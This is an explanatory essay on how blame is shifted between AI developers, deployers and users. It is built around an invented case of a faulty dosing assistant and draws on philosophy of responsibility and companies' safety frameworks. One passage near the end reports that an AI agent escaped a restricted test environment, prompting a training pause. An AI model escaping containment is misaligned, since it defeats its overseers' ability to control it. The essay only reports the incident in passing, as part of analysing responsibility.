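# How AI developers, deployers and users shift blame along the chain, and how the law responds

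## Who is involved when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system harms someone, several parties have usually contributed. One company trained the model, another built a service on it, and a user typed in a question and acted on the answer. Each can claim that another party should have prevented the harm, or that pressure left it no acceptable choice. Philosophers studied this problem in governments and large companies before it arose in computing, and courts have long dealt with accidents that have more than one cause. AI complicates the problem because the suppliers in a chain may know little about one another, and the system itself appears to make its own decisions.

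### The chain from developer to affected person

A developer trains and releases a model. A deployer offers others a service built on that model. The user is the person or firm that operates the service and receives its output. The affected person is whoever is harmed, and may never have used the system or agreed to any terms. "Upstream" means closer to the model's training, and "downstream" means closer to the harm.

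These parties know different things. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe almost the same four roles, though they call the affected person the "recipient". They say developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users best understand their own purposes, and so how serious a failure would be, but they may never hear of faults that a developer or deployer has already found.

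Control is just as uneven. The developer decides how to train and test the model, and often keeps control of it after the sale because customers typically use a large model over the internet while it runs on the supplier's infrastructure. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that such suppliers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, while a customer's whole business may depend on it. The deployer controls the service around the model, including which human checks to keep. The user controls the input and decides whether to act on the output.

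AI developers are now further removed from how their systems are used. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares today's general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, with AI systems built for a single task, such as credit scoring. The developer and customer of a single-task system often worked together, and both could foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a customer is using it to work on medicines.

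Real chains have more than four links. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples in which a cloud company hosts the model, a data firm supplies material for further training, and the finished system retrieves information from sources that keep changing. An AI agent that gives financial advice may rely on separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. It may also call an outside web service whose operator doesn't know the service is part of the chain. Four roles are still enough to describe the moral and legal problem, because the additional parties mostly make the same excuses.

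### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer's own tests show that its model sometimes confirms wrong medicine doses. The developer releases the model without fixing the fault because a rival is about to launch. A pharmacy chain builds an assistant on the model and removes pharmacist review because customers dislike waiting. A caregiver enters the wrong body weight for a patient and skips a warning. The assistant approves an unsafe dose, and the patient suffers a loss of $100,000.

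The case is simpler than a real one because everyone's conduct and motives are given at the start, whereas a real claimant would have to uncover them. But it leaves open whether the developer told the pharmacy chain about the test results, and some answers depend on that.

### How the EU AI Act's terms differ

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses some of the same terms for different parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so the Act's deployer is closer to what most people would call a user. Reed and colleagues find this unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firms between developers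 and users.

| Role | In the pharmacy case | Nearest term in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Deployer | The pharmacy chain | Provider of an AI system ("downstream provider"), and probably a deployer too |
| User | The caregiver | Deployer, but only if the caregiver acts professionally |
| Affected person | The patient | Affected person, a phrase that Article 3 leaves undefined |

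A daughter looking after her father at home therefore has no deployer's duties, but a care agency would. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 2, which contains the same exemption for purely personal activity and also applies the Act to affected persons in the Union.

The role of provider can pass from one firm to another. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm that makes an existing AI system "high-risk" (a legal category with heavier duties) by changing its purpose becomes the system's provider. The original provider no longer has that role for that system but must cooperate with the new one. Since amendments in 2026, this cooperation expressly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes where relevant. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into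 a high-risk one.

The pharmacy case is closer to that of a supplier whose model becomes a component of somebody else's high-risk system. The Act requires a written agreement on the information and help such a supplier will give, but Schnurr observes that it leaves the content of the agreement largely open. So if the assistant counts as high-risk, the Act makes it more likely that the developer will share its test results with the pharmacy chain, but doesn't guarantee it. These regulatory duties also don't settle who compensates the patient.

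### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

The question "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame, who must explain it, or who must pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which concerns only who must pay.

On the usual test, conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and many people's conduct can meet that test. The patient would probably have been safe if the developer had fixed the fault, the chain had kept its pharmacists on review, or the caregiver had typed the right weight, so all three failures are causes. The rival's launch plans and the customers' impatience with queues are also causes in a weaker sense, though hardly anyone would blame the customers. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Joel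 Feinberg's distinction between one causal factor among many and the factor that people cite as "the cause". Which factor people cite depends partly on what we expect of someone in that position. An oil executive who neglected his duty may count as one of the main causes of a disaster even if he contributed less to it than the crew on the rig.

On the standard view that Thompson sets out, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance and compulsion come in degrees, so two parties can both deserve blame, but one can deserve more. Most of the excuses in the pharmacy case are claims of ignorance or compulsion.

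The duty to explain is also separate. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum. The forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee, can question the actor, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. People who did nothing wrong can have this obligation because of the office they hold. A chief pharmacist who had argued against dropping the review might still have to account for the decision.

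A party under strict liability must pay compensation even if nobody shows it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from the victim to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, object to putting the full burden on any one party because that does not match where moral responsibility lies. Both positions can be right, because the law can require a party to pay the patient's $100,000 without finding that it behaved worst.

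### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of "many hands". He rejected the usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank or spreading it over the whole group, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to look at what each official did and what excuses each could offer.

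In his later paper, Thompson conceded that even after we have given every individual a share of the blame, the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of the shares. His remedy was to appoint named people in advance to look for defects in the organisation's structure and get them corrected, so that we know whom to blame after the next failure. At the pharmacy chain, that would be somebody whose job was to ask what would catch a bad dose once the pharmacists stopped checking.

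The pharmacy case involves far fewer people than a government department, and it is clear what each party did. This makes it a useful test of the regress argument, the argument that each party's constraint shifts the blame to another party until no one is to blame. In this case, the argument can't depend on missing facts about who did what.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing and described three other barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited all four for machine learning and found that the problem of many hands had got worse. Software firms had always used components from other firms, but now they also build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many people.

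She used the label "bugs" for the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody can help. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate in testing and in use. Its makers can dismiss every mistaken diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, as if human decisions had not produced that figure. The developer in the pharmacy case has a weaker excuse, because it had found the particular kind of error in its own tests and delayed the repair for a commercial reason.

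Another excuse is to make the computer a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. Once people have found one explanation for an injury, they also tend to underrate the human part in it. Cooper and colleagues describe how a company can alternate between this excuse and the previous one. If critics reply that good average performance does not excuse a particular injury, the company calls the injury a bug. If they reject that explanation, the company says the system performed within its specification.

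The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, comes from business practice. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products and disclaim responsibility for what the products do, often in terms that the customer clicks through. The patient in the pharmacy case never agreed to any such terms. Cooper and colleagues add a newer variant, in which firms blame the user for misusing a system whose interface was unclear or misleading. They give accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example. A caregiver who skipped a warning could easily be blamed in the same way, and whether that is fair depends largely on how clear the warning was.

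### The accountability horizon

Nissenbaum was writing about software that a single firm put together and sold. Cobbe and colleagues argue that an AI product now often comes from several firms working at once, each keeping control of its own part. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see its supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing of the connections beyond.

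Even when few actors are involved, each may lack information that another has. In the pharmacy case, the developer may not know that the pharmacy chain has dropped pharmacist review. The pharmacy chain doesn't know about the test results unless the developer shares them, and the caregiver probably knows neither fact. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both the making and the use of a system to assess its risks reliably. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies heavily on risk assessment.

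Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may not know of a risk from upstream: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when separately made technologies interact. The developer in the pharmacy case can't claim it was unaware of the dosing fault, so if the pharmacy chain did not know about the fault, it was because the developer did not disclose it.

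Companies may also be unaware of things they could have found out. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI suppliers typically do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend. They suggest "know your customer" rules like those in financial services, though these would let a supplier see only a step or two further along the chain. On Thompson's account, ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse a manager who failed to foresee the exact mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. For example, a pharmacy chain that removes pharmacists from the process can hardly claim that a dosing error was unforeseeable.

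### The replies

To explain the patient's loss, the developer would point to its rival, which was going to launch whether or not the developer stopped to fix the fault. The pharmacy chain would point to customers who did not want to wait for a pharmacist, and the caregiver to the assistant's answer approving the dose. All three could also say that the model made the mistake.

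## The argument that no one in the chain is to blame

Each reply in the pharmacy case appeals to a constraint: the party claims that someone or something else left it no acceptable alternative. Some of these claims sound reasonable one at a time. Put together, they make up the regress argument, which has four premises:

1. A party is to blame for a harm only if we could reasonably have expected it to act otherwise.
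2. We cannot reasonably expect a party to act otherwise when someone or something else has constrained it.
3. When a constraint excuses a party, its blame moves to the source of the constraint.
4. Every party in the chain acted under such a constraint.

The conclusion is that the blame rests on no one.

If a constraint removes blame and every party was constrained, then no party in the chain is to blame. This conclusion doesn't depend on the premise that blame moves from one party to another. The premise matters because it makes each excuse easier to accept. We are more willing to excuse the pharmacy chain if we think the developer will answer for the harm. Once we excuse the developer too, we lose that reason for excusing the pharmacy chain, but we have already done so. The premise also fits badly with the conclusion, because if blame only moves between parties, some party must still be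 to blame.

### Where the trail of blame can end

Suppose we draw an arrow from each party to whatever it names as its constraint, counting any outside firm that could deserve blame, such as the rival, as another party. If there are *n* parties and we follow the arrows, then after *n* steps we have either left the group or returned to a party we have already visited, so a finite chain cannot produce an endless regress. The arrows must stop at a party without a good excuse, form a circle, or end at something that cannot deserve blame.

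The developer might be to blame. The caregiver relied on the assistant's approval. The pharmacy chain offered the assistant with no pharmacist overseeing it but, let us suppose, had never heard of the dosing fault. The developer knew of the fault and could have told the pharmacy chain. Unless the rival's launch was a good reason to keep quiet, the developer has no excuse for its silence, and not every party was constrained in the way the argument requires.

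Blame can run in a circle. A developer says it had to release its model because a rival was about to launch, and the rival can say it was hurrying because of the developer. Both firms helped create the pressure they blame.

If we trace the blame from the pharmacy chain, we reach its customers and no further. No single customer asked it to remove the pharmacists, and disliking a queue is not wrong. If we trace it from the caregiver, we may end at the model, which approved the dose but, on the usual view, can't deserve blame. It is more plausible that the blame stayed with the chain and the caregiver than that it vanished. When a captain throws cargo overboard in a storm, we ask whether a sensible captain would have done the same in that weather. The same question applies to a pharmacy chain whose customers are impatient.

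### Whether pressure leaves a choice

The premise about reasonable expectation is the strongest of the four. It explains why we don't blame a bank teller for a robbery that she could have stopped only by seriously risking her life. The example comes from Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation*, a study of how decision procedures distribute moral responsibility. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is capable of acting autonomously, her conduct helped cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to contribute to it. The alternative need not have been certain to prevent the outcome, which matters in a supply chain because, however careful one party is, another's carelessness can still cause harm.

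A well-known objection to tying blame to alternatives comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He imagined a person who does something for his own reasons, unaware that somebody stands ready to force him if he hesitates. The person has no alternative, yet he still seems to be to blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, accepts Frankfurt's lesson that "I could not have done otherwise" is not always an excuse. A company could be in a similar position. If the developer would have released the faulty model even without a rival, the rival's launch can't excuse it. In the pharmacy case the developer released the model because of the rival, so its excuse at least survives this objection.

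Companies also tend to conflate excuses with justifications. Rosen distinguishes whether an act was wrong from whether the agent is to blame for it. A company offering an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies blame, whereas one offering a justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. "We had no choice but to release" is an excuse. "Patients were better off with our model than with the rival's" is a justification, by which the company claims there is no blame to pass on. The pharmacy chain might try to show that faster service helped more patients than the loss of pharmacist review harmed, but it would then have to defend its decision on the merits. It could argue in the alternative that it had no real choice, but it couldn't combine two partial defences into a complete one.

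The premise that a constraint removes blame is weaker, because many constraints are only pressures. Rosen criticises a similar inference in the free-will debate, that if something caused an action, the agent was forced into it. A sugar cube in an airtight jar is still soluble, even though it cannot dissolve there. Similarly, a person can have the capacity to refrain from stealing even when causes lead her to steal. The rival's launch may fully explain why the developer released the model when it did, but the developer may still have been capable of waiting.

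A defender of the premise can fairly reply that we don't always expect people to refuse when they can. The bank teller was physically capable of refusing the robber, and we still don't expect it of her. If a month's delay would have bankrupted the developer, perhaps we couldn't reasonably expect it to delay either. But what we can reasonably expect depends on what is at stake on both sides. The developer put patients at risk to protect its sales, which is harder to excuse than giving up a bank's money to save one's own life. Severe pressure might reduce the developer's blame without removing it.

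Whether pressure excuses someone also depends on where it came from. Rosen describes a man, Gus, who assaults someone after a drug has destroyed his self-control. Gus may have an excuse if somebody drugged him against his will, but not if he took the drug deliberately to find out what depravity is like, even though he was equally out of control in both cases. Similarly, if the developer had promised its investors a launch date before it began testing, it would be largely responsible for having so few options in the final week.

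Even a severe constraint limits only some of a party's choices. A rival's launch can pressure a company to release its product sooner, but it doesn't prevent the company from telling customers about a known fault.

| Party | Constraint it names | What it could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A rival is about to launch | Block dosing questions until it had fixed the fault, or tell customers about the test results |
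| Pharmacy chain | Customers dislike waiting | Keep pharmacist review for the riskiest medicines, or let customers choose to wait for it |
| Caregiver | The assistant approved the dose | Read the warning and check the patient's weight |

None of these steps looks ruinous, though a real company would no doubt dispute the costs. The best defence of the premise that every party was constrained is that competition and lack of time press on everyone. That is true, but serious pressure removes blame only if it leaves no reasonable alternative, and not every party in the pharmacy case was under pressure of that kind. The regress argument needs "constraint" to mean the same thing in both premises, and in this case one of them is false whether the word means any serious pressure or only the kind that removes blame.

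Every party in a chain could really lack a reasonable alternative. If careful testing had missed the fault, the pharmacists had stayed on review, and the caregiver had typed in a wrong weight from a hospital letter through no one's carelessness, we would call the patient's injury an accident, and "no one is to blame" would be true.

### Whether blame has to move

How much blame a party deserves depends on what it did, what it knew and how its conduct led to the harm. Learning that the caregiver skipped a warning doesn't change any of those facts about the developer, so it doesn't reduce the developer's blame. People often talk as if it did, because they treat each harm as having a fixed amount of blame to divide.

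In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) consider a committee in which all three members vote yes when two votes would have been enough. No member could have changed the result alone. Duijf and Van De Putte still hold each member responsible, without dividing the responsibility by three, because each could have cast a vote that did more to avoid the result.

Blame can appear to move from one party to another when the second party has done something wrong of its own. We blame the robber for the bank's loss and not the teller. The robber deserves blame for the threat, and would deserve it even if the teller had secretly been his accomplice. Similarly, if the developer had lied to the pharmacy chain about its tests, we would blame the chain less and the developer more, for the lie. So when we excuse someone who was under pressure, it makes sense to look at whoever applied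 the pressure, though they may have done nothing wrong, as with the pharmacy's customers.

Part of the confusion probably comes from assuming that blame, like compensation, has to add up to a fixed total. The patient lost $100,000, so whatever one party pays toward that sum, the others don't have to pay. Blaming one party doesn't reduce the others' blame in this way.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

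Philosophers have also used regresses to cast doubt on blame without confusing pressure with compulsion. The most sweeping is the Basic Argument in Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). It holds that people act as they do because of the way they are mentally. To be truly responsible for their actions, they must therefore be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in some mental respects, which means they must have chosen to be that way. But a reasoned choice requires principles of choice, such as values and preferences, and people would have to be responsible for those too. They must then have chosen those principles in light of earlier ones, and so on. No one can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that no one is truly responsible for anything.

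The argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. If chance helps form someone's character, that person is no more responsible for the chance than for their genes. Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that God could justly send some people to hell and others to heaven. He concludes that, ultimately, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

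Strawson discusses three replies:

- Compatibilists think that responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. For them, it is enough that a person acts free of certain constraints, such as threats or compulsive impulses. Strawson grants that people can be responsible in this sense, but denies that it makes punishment ultimately just.
- The philosopher Robert Kane argues that people partly make themselves through hard choices whose outcome nothing determines in advance. Strawson asks why someone whose effort of will happens to turn out well isn't merely lucky.
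- Others picture a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides independently of it. Strawson answers that this self would also decide as it does because of the way it is.

The compatibilist reply seems to be enough for the pharmacy case. Someone who asks whether the developer is to blame wants to know whether it could reasonably have disclosed a fault it knew about, not whether its managers created their own characters from nothing. The patient's complaint doesn't depend on that stronger idea of responsibility, though Strawson insists, perhaps rightly, that it is central to ordinary thought about responsibility.

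His regress also differs from the one in the supply chain. It goes back through a single person's history and never ends, because each choice requires an earlier one. In the supply chain, the developer can shift blame through only a few firms.

### Rosen's regress of culpable ignorance

Rosen begins with ignorance, an excuse that nearly everyone accepts. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who works in a gym. He presses what he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill and injures Mary. Since people can't decide at will what to believe, we have to look for something John did earlier that kept him ignorant, such as throwing away the operating booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act".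 But if John didn't realise he ought to read the booklet, we have to ask whether he is to blame for that ignorance, and the search goes back another step. It ends only if we find something John did while fully aware that he shouldn't. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*.

Rosen published the full argument in 2004, and FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) reconstructs it in ten steps. The last steps lead to a general scepticism about blame. People who seem to be acting against their better judgement may have temporarily persuaded themselves that the act is justified, so we can never be confident that a particular wrong was due to real akrasia. We should therefore suspend judgement about whether anyone is to blame.

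Rosen counts moral ignorance as an excuse too, so his argument might help even the developer, which knew about the dosing fault. In his 1999 notes, he imagines a woman, Bonnie, who takes a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but she thinks other people's claims count for very little. Rosen treats this as ignorance of how much those claims matter. A virus gave Bonnie this outlook, and she has since reflected on it carefully, so he thinks she isn't to blame for it. A manager at the developer who knew about the fault but sincerely believed the launch mattered more might claim to be in a similar position.

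FitzPatrick first rejects the sceptical steps. We can often tell that people knew better, because they felt guilty at the time, admitted it later, or hid what they were doing. He discusses a doctor who orders the wrong blood type for a transfusion because she didn't double-check the chart. She may be blameless if this was a single lapse, but if she knew that she was forgetful and arranged no backup, to avoid cost or embarrassment, she knowingly took a risk. Evidence of concealment would count against the developer in the same way, though FitzPatrick admits that it isn't conclusive, because people sometimes hide things they believe to be right when they expect others to disagree.

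His deeper objection is that akrasia isn't necessary for blame. He thinks we should ask what the person could reasonably have done to avoid or correct the ignorance. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who regards his treatment of poor families as "permissibly aggressive". Potter may never have acted against his own judgement, but he has lived for years in the same town as people who see things differently, and he is capable of understanding them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the view, ignorance is blameworthy when it comes from vices such as arrogance or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Critics object that FitzPatrick requires people to know that an ordinary act is wrong before we blame them directly for it, but doesn't require the same for a failure to inquire. He needs to explain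 the difference. Still, his test seems closer to how we judge companies, since few people would excuse a firm because its managers had never considered that patients matter more than launch dates.

On either view, the three parties are not equally to blame. Rosen himself says that an expert whom others trust with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was very hard to find out. The pharmacy chain, unlike the caregiver, is in that position. It could have asked the developer how often the model got doses wrong. If it didn't, its ignorance of the test results is a poor excuse, even if the developer volunteered nothing. The caregiver's typing error looks like a plain slip, which Rosen would excuse unless it came from an earlier fault, but skipping the warning is closer to throwing away the booklet.

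### Whether a company can excuse only itself

A developer that relied on Strawson's argument could not keep blaming the caregiver for skipping the warning. It would also lose any ultimate claim to deserve credit for its successes. Rosen's sceptical conclusion is just as general, because it would require us to suspend judgement about everyone.

Without that sceptical ending, the regress of ignorance does distinguish between the parties by what they knew. The developer has the weakest excuse because it had the test results on file. Its remaining excuse is that it sincerely thought the launch more important than the patients' safety, which few companies would want to say in public. FitzPatrick makes a similar point about an adulterer, who might do himself more harm than good by telling his wife that he had believed the affair was justified.

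If commercial pressure excuses the developer, it should also excuse others whom the developer would want to hold responsible, such as an employee who fakes a test result to meet a deadline or a supplier who sells the developer defective equipment to stay in business. The developer can reply that it was under much heavier pressure. That may be true, and it is a legitimate kind of excuse. But it requires evidence of how heavy the pressure was and what else the developer could have done, and at most it excuses only the developer.

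### Whether a group can be to blame when no member is

The same puzzle can arise inside a single firm, because people make its decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Joel Feinberg's classification of collective responsibility, which includes cases where a group is at fault but its individual members are not. The best-known argument that such cases exist is the discursive dilemma, which Philip Pettit introduced in 2001 and later developed with Christian List.

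Suppose the developer asks three reviewers to help decide whether to release the model. Each reviewer answers three questions, and the developer releases the model only if a majority says yes to each one. The reviewers don't vote on the release itself.

| Question | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dosing fault rare enough? | No | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
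| Will customers' own checks catch it? | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Is the warning clear enough? | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Should the company release the model? (not on the form) | No | No | No | **No** |

Every reviewer thinks the model should stay off the market, but each of the three questions on the form gets two yes votes, so the release goes ahead. In a similar case, Pettit concludes that no member can be held responsible for the decision. He thinks the group can be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and can act on its judgement. A company with a working review process appears to meet those conditions. Duijf and Van De Putte also quote Pettit's practical reason for blaming groups, which is that if we never do, nobody will answer for some actions and people will take advantage of this.

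### Responsibility voids

A responsibility void is an outcome that individuals together brought about but for which no individual is responsible. Writers also call this a "responsibility gap", though that term often refers to harm done by an AI system that cannot itself bear responsibility. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call conclusions like Pettit's too quick, based on their three conditions for responsibility: agency, causal contribution and a reasonable alternative.

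For causal contribution they use the legal NESS test, under which a vote is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Reviewer A's yes vote on customers' checks meets this test because only A and C voted yes on that question, so there would have been no majority without A. Each reviewer could also have stopped the release by voting no on all three questions. If doing so was a reasonable option, all three are responsible.

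In 2011, Braham and van Hees argued that responsibility voids arise in committees only under rather special conditions. They restate two kinds of void in *Voids or Fragmentation*. A *normative void* arises if morality forbids members to vote against their honest opinion on a question. The reviewers would then have had no acceptable way to block the release. An *epistemic void* arises if every member has a justified but false belief that rules out the relevant possibilities. For example, each reviewer might have good grounds to be certain that the other two will block the release, so her own vote seems to make no difference.

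Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is usually acceptable, so the normative void disappears. A safety review is a harder case than most, because the company needs honest answers to questions such as whether a warning is clear, and reviewers who vote no on everything to stop a release make the review less informative. But the reviewers could do more than fill in the form. Any of them could have told the others that she opposed the release overall and asked for a vote on that question. There is a void only if the reviewers had no acceptable way to object, and the table doesn't show that.

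In the later paper, Braham and van Hees also limit the claim that voids are rare, saying that their 2011 arguments are not very convincing outside committees. They describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to settle on a place. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a strategy more likely to succeed, so on this account neither is responsible. A developer and a pharmacy chain could fail to coordinate in the same way, for example if one assumed weights were in kilograms and the other in pounds. Unlike the friends, who had no way of finding out once they had set off, the two firms could have asked each other before anyone used the assistant.

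Duijf and Van De Putte agree that the discursive dilemma produces no void if members may vote as they like, but they show that other voting rules can. In their example, three experts advise on a farm policy by answering three questions: whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if the majority answer on inequality is no and the majority answers on surplus and need match. Suppose all three experts answer that the policy would create no inequality and would produce a surplus, but that society doesn't need one. The government rejects the policy, and this turns out to be a mistake. If an expert had changed her answer on the surplus, it would have helped avoid the rejection with some combinations of the other two experts' votes and hurt with others. No alternative vote was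 at least as good in every case and better in some. Each expert therefore did as much as she could to avoid the rejection, so nobody is responsible for it.

The problem arises because a yes to the question about the surplus sometimes favours the policy and sometimes counts against it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids cannot arise if a yes on any given criterion either always favours a proposal or always counts against it. Their proof assumes that members know the rule, may give any answer, and do not know how the others will vote. The developer's release review satisfies the condition about criteria, because a yes to any of its questions can only help the case for release. A company that wanted to avoid voids could keep to rules of this kind.

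However, Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never produces voids, and everyone responsible for an outcome is always responsible for exactly the same features of it, then one person must be able to dictate the result. So when power is shared, we must accept either possible voids or what they call fragmentation, where different people may be responsible for different features of the outcome. The pharmacy case looks fragmented. The developer is responsible for releasing a model with a known fault, the pharmacy chain for the missing pharmacist, and the caregiver for the wrong weight. Braham and van Hees warn that fragmentation gives people who want to escape blame something to argue about, because somebody has to judge which features matter most. But anyone who argues about who deserves more blame already assumes that some of those involved deserve it.

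Responsibility can also depend on the order of decisions. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which a party is responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. If three factories act at the same time and together kill the fish, none of them is responsible under this test, and the paper describes simultaneous decisions as probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible. Parties in a supply chain mostly act in turn. By the time the caregiver entered the patient's weight, everyone else had already made their mistakes, and entering the right weight would probably still have kept the patient safe. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) proves that, under its definitions, there is always a responsible party when only two agents decide in turn, but there may be none when three or more do.

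The same paper observes that when no one is responsible, the managers who assign the tasks or the bodies that set the rules are often to blame for that gap. Somebody at the developer decided to have three reviewers answer separate questions and to ask none of them whether to release the model.

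## Competition as an excuse

The developer in the pharmacy case released a model with a known dosing fault because a rival was about to launch. A developer that cites competition in this way could mean any of three things:

- "A rival would have done it anyway." The harm would have happened whatever the developer did, so its own release made no difference.
- "Holding back would ruin us." The developer could have prevented the harm, but only at a cost that nobody could reasonably expect it to bear.
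- "A worse actor would take our place." If the developer had held back, a less careful company or a hostile government would have gained ground, and more people would have suffered.

In Rosen's terms, the claim about ruin is an excuse and the claim about a worse actor is a justification. A developer also can't easily say both that its release made no difference to patients and that the release protected them from a worse product.

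### What developers say about their rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework for handling severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons. All three companies let some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the company considers before releasing a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm. One consideration is what other public models can do and how well their makers have protected them. If similar models have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This can be correct for a single release, because an attacker who already gets help from one model may gain little from another. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify its own weak safeguards.

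The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions to a similar idea. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming the release. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions. The duty to stay more protective than the rival should at least stop two firms from citing each other to keep lowering their standards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company still used it to classify a new model in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1.

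Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a "collective action problem", in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful firms would lose their ability to do safety research. The company changed its policy because it forecast this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen".

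Anthropic still promises to delay its models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay them for as long as it needs to match its competitors' safety, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, when competitive pressure is strongest. Beyond these two promises, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

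Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments hadn't seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a governance institute, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic could then cite those companies as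 a reason to loosen its commitments further.

None of this means that caution would bankrupt anyone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI survived the pause, but a small firm with little cash might not.

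People inside these companies also treat holding back as a real option. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Losing profit is a much weaker constraint than losing the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told her the company might hold back "even when it costs us", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it has no choice.

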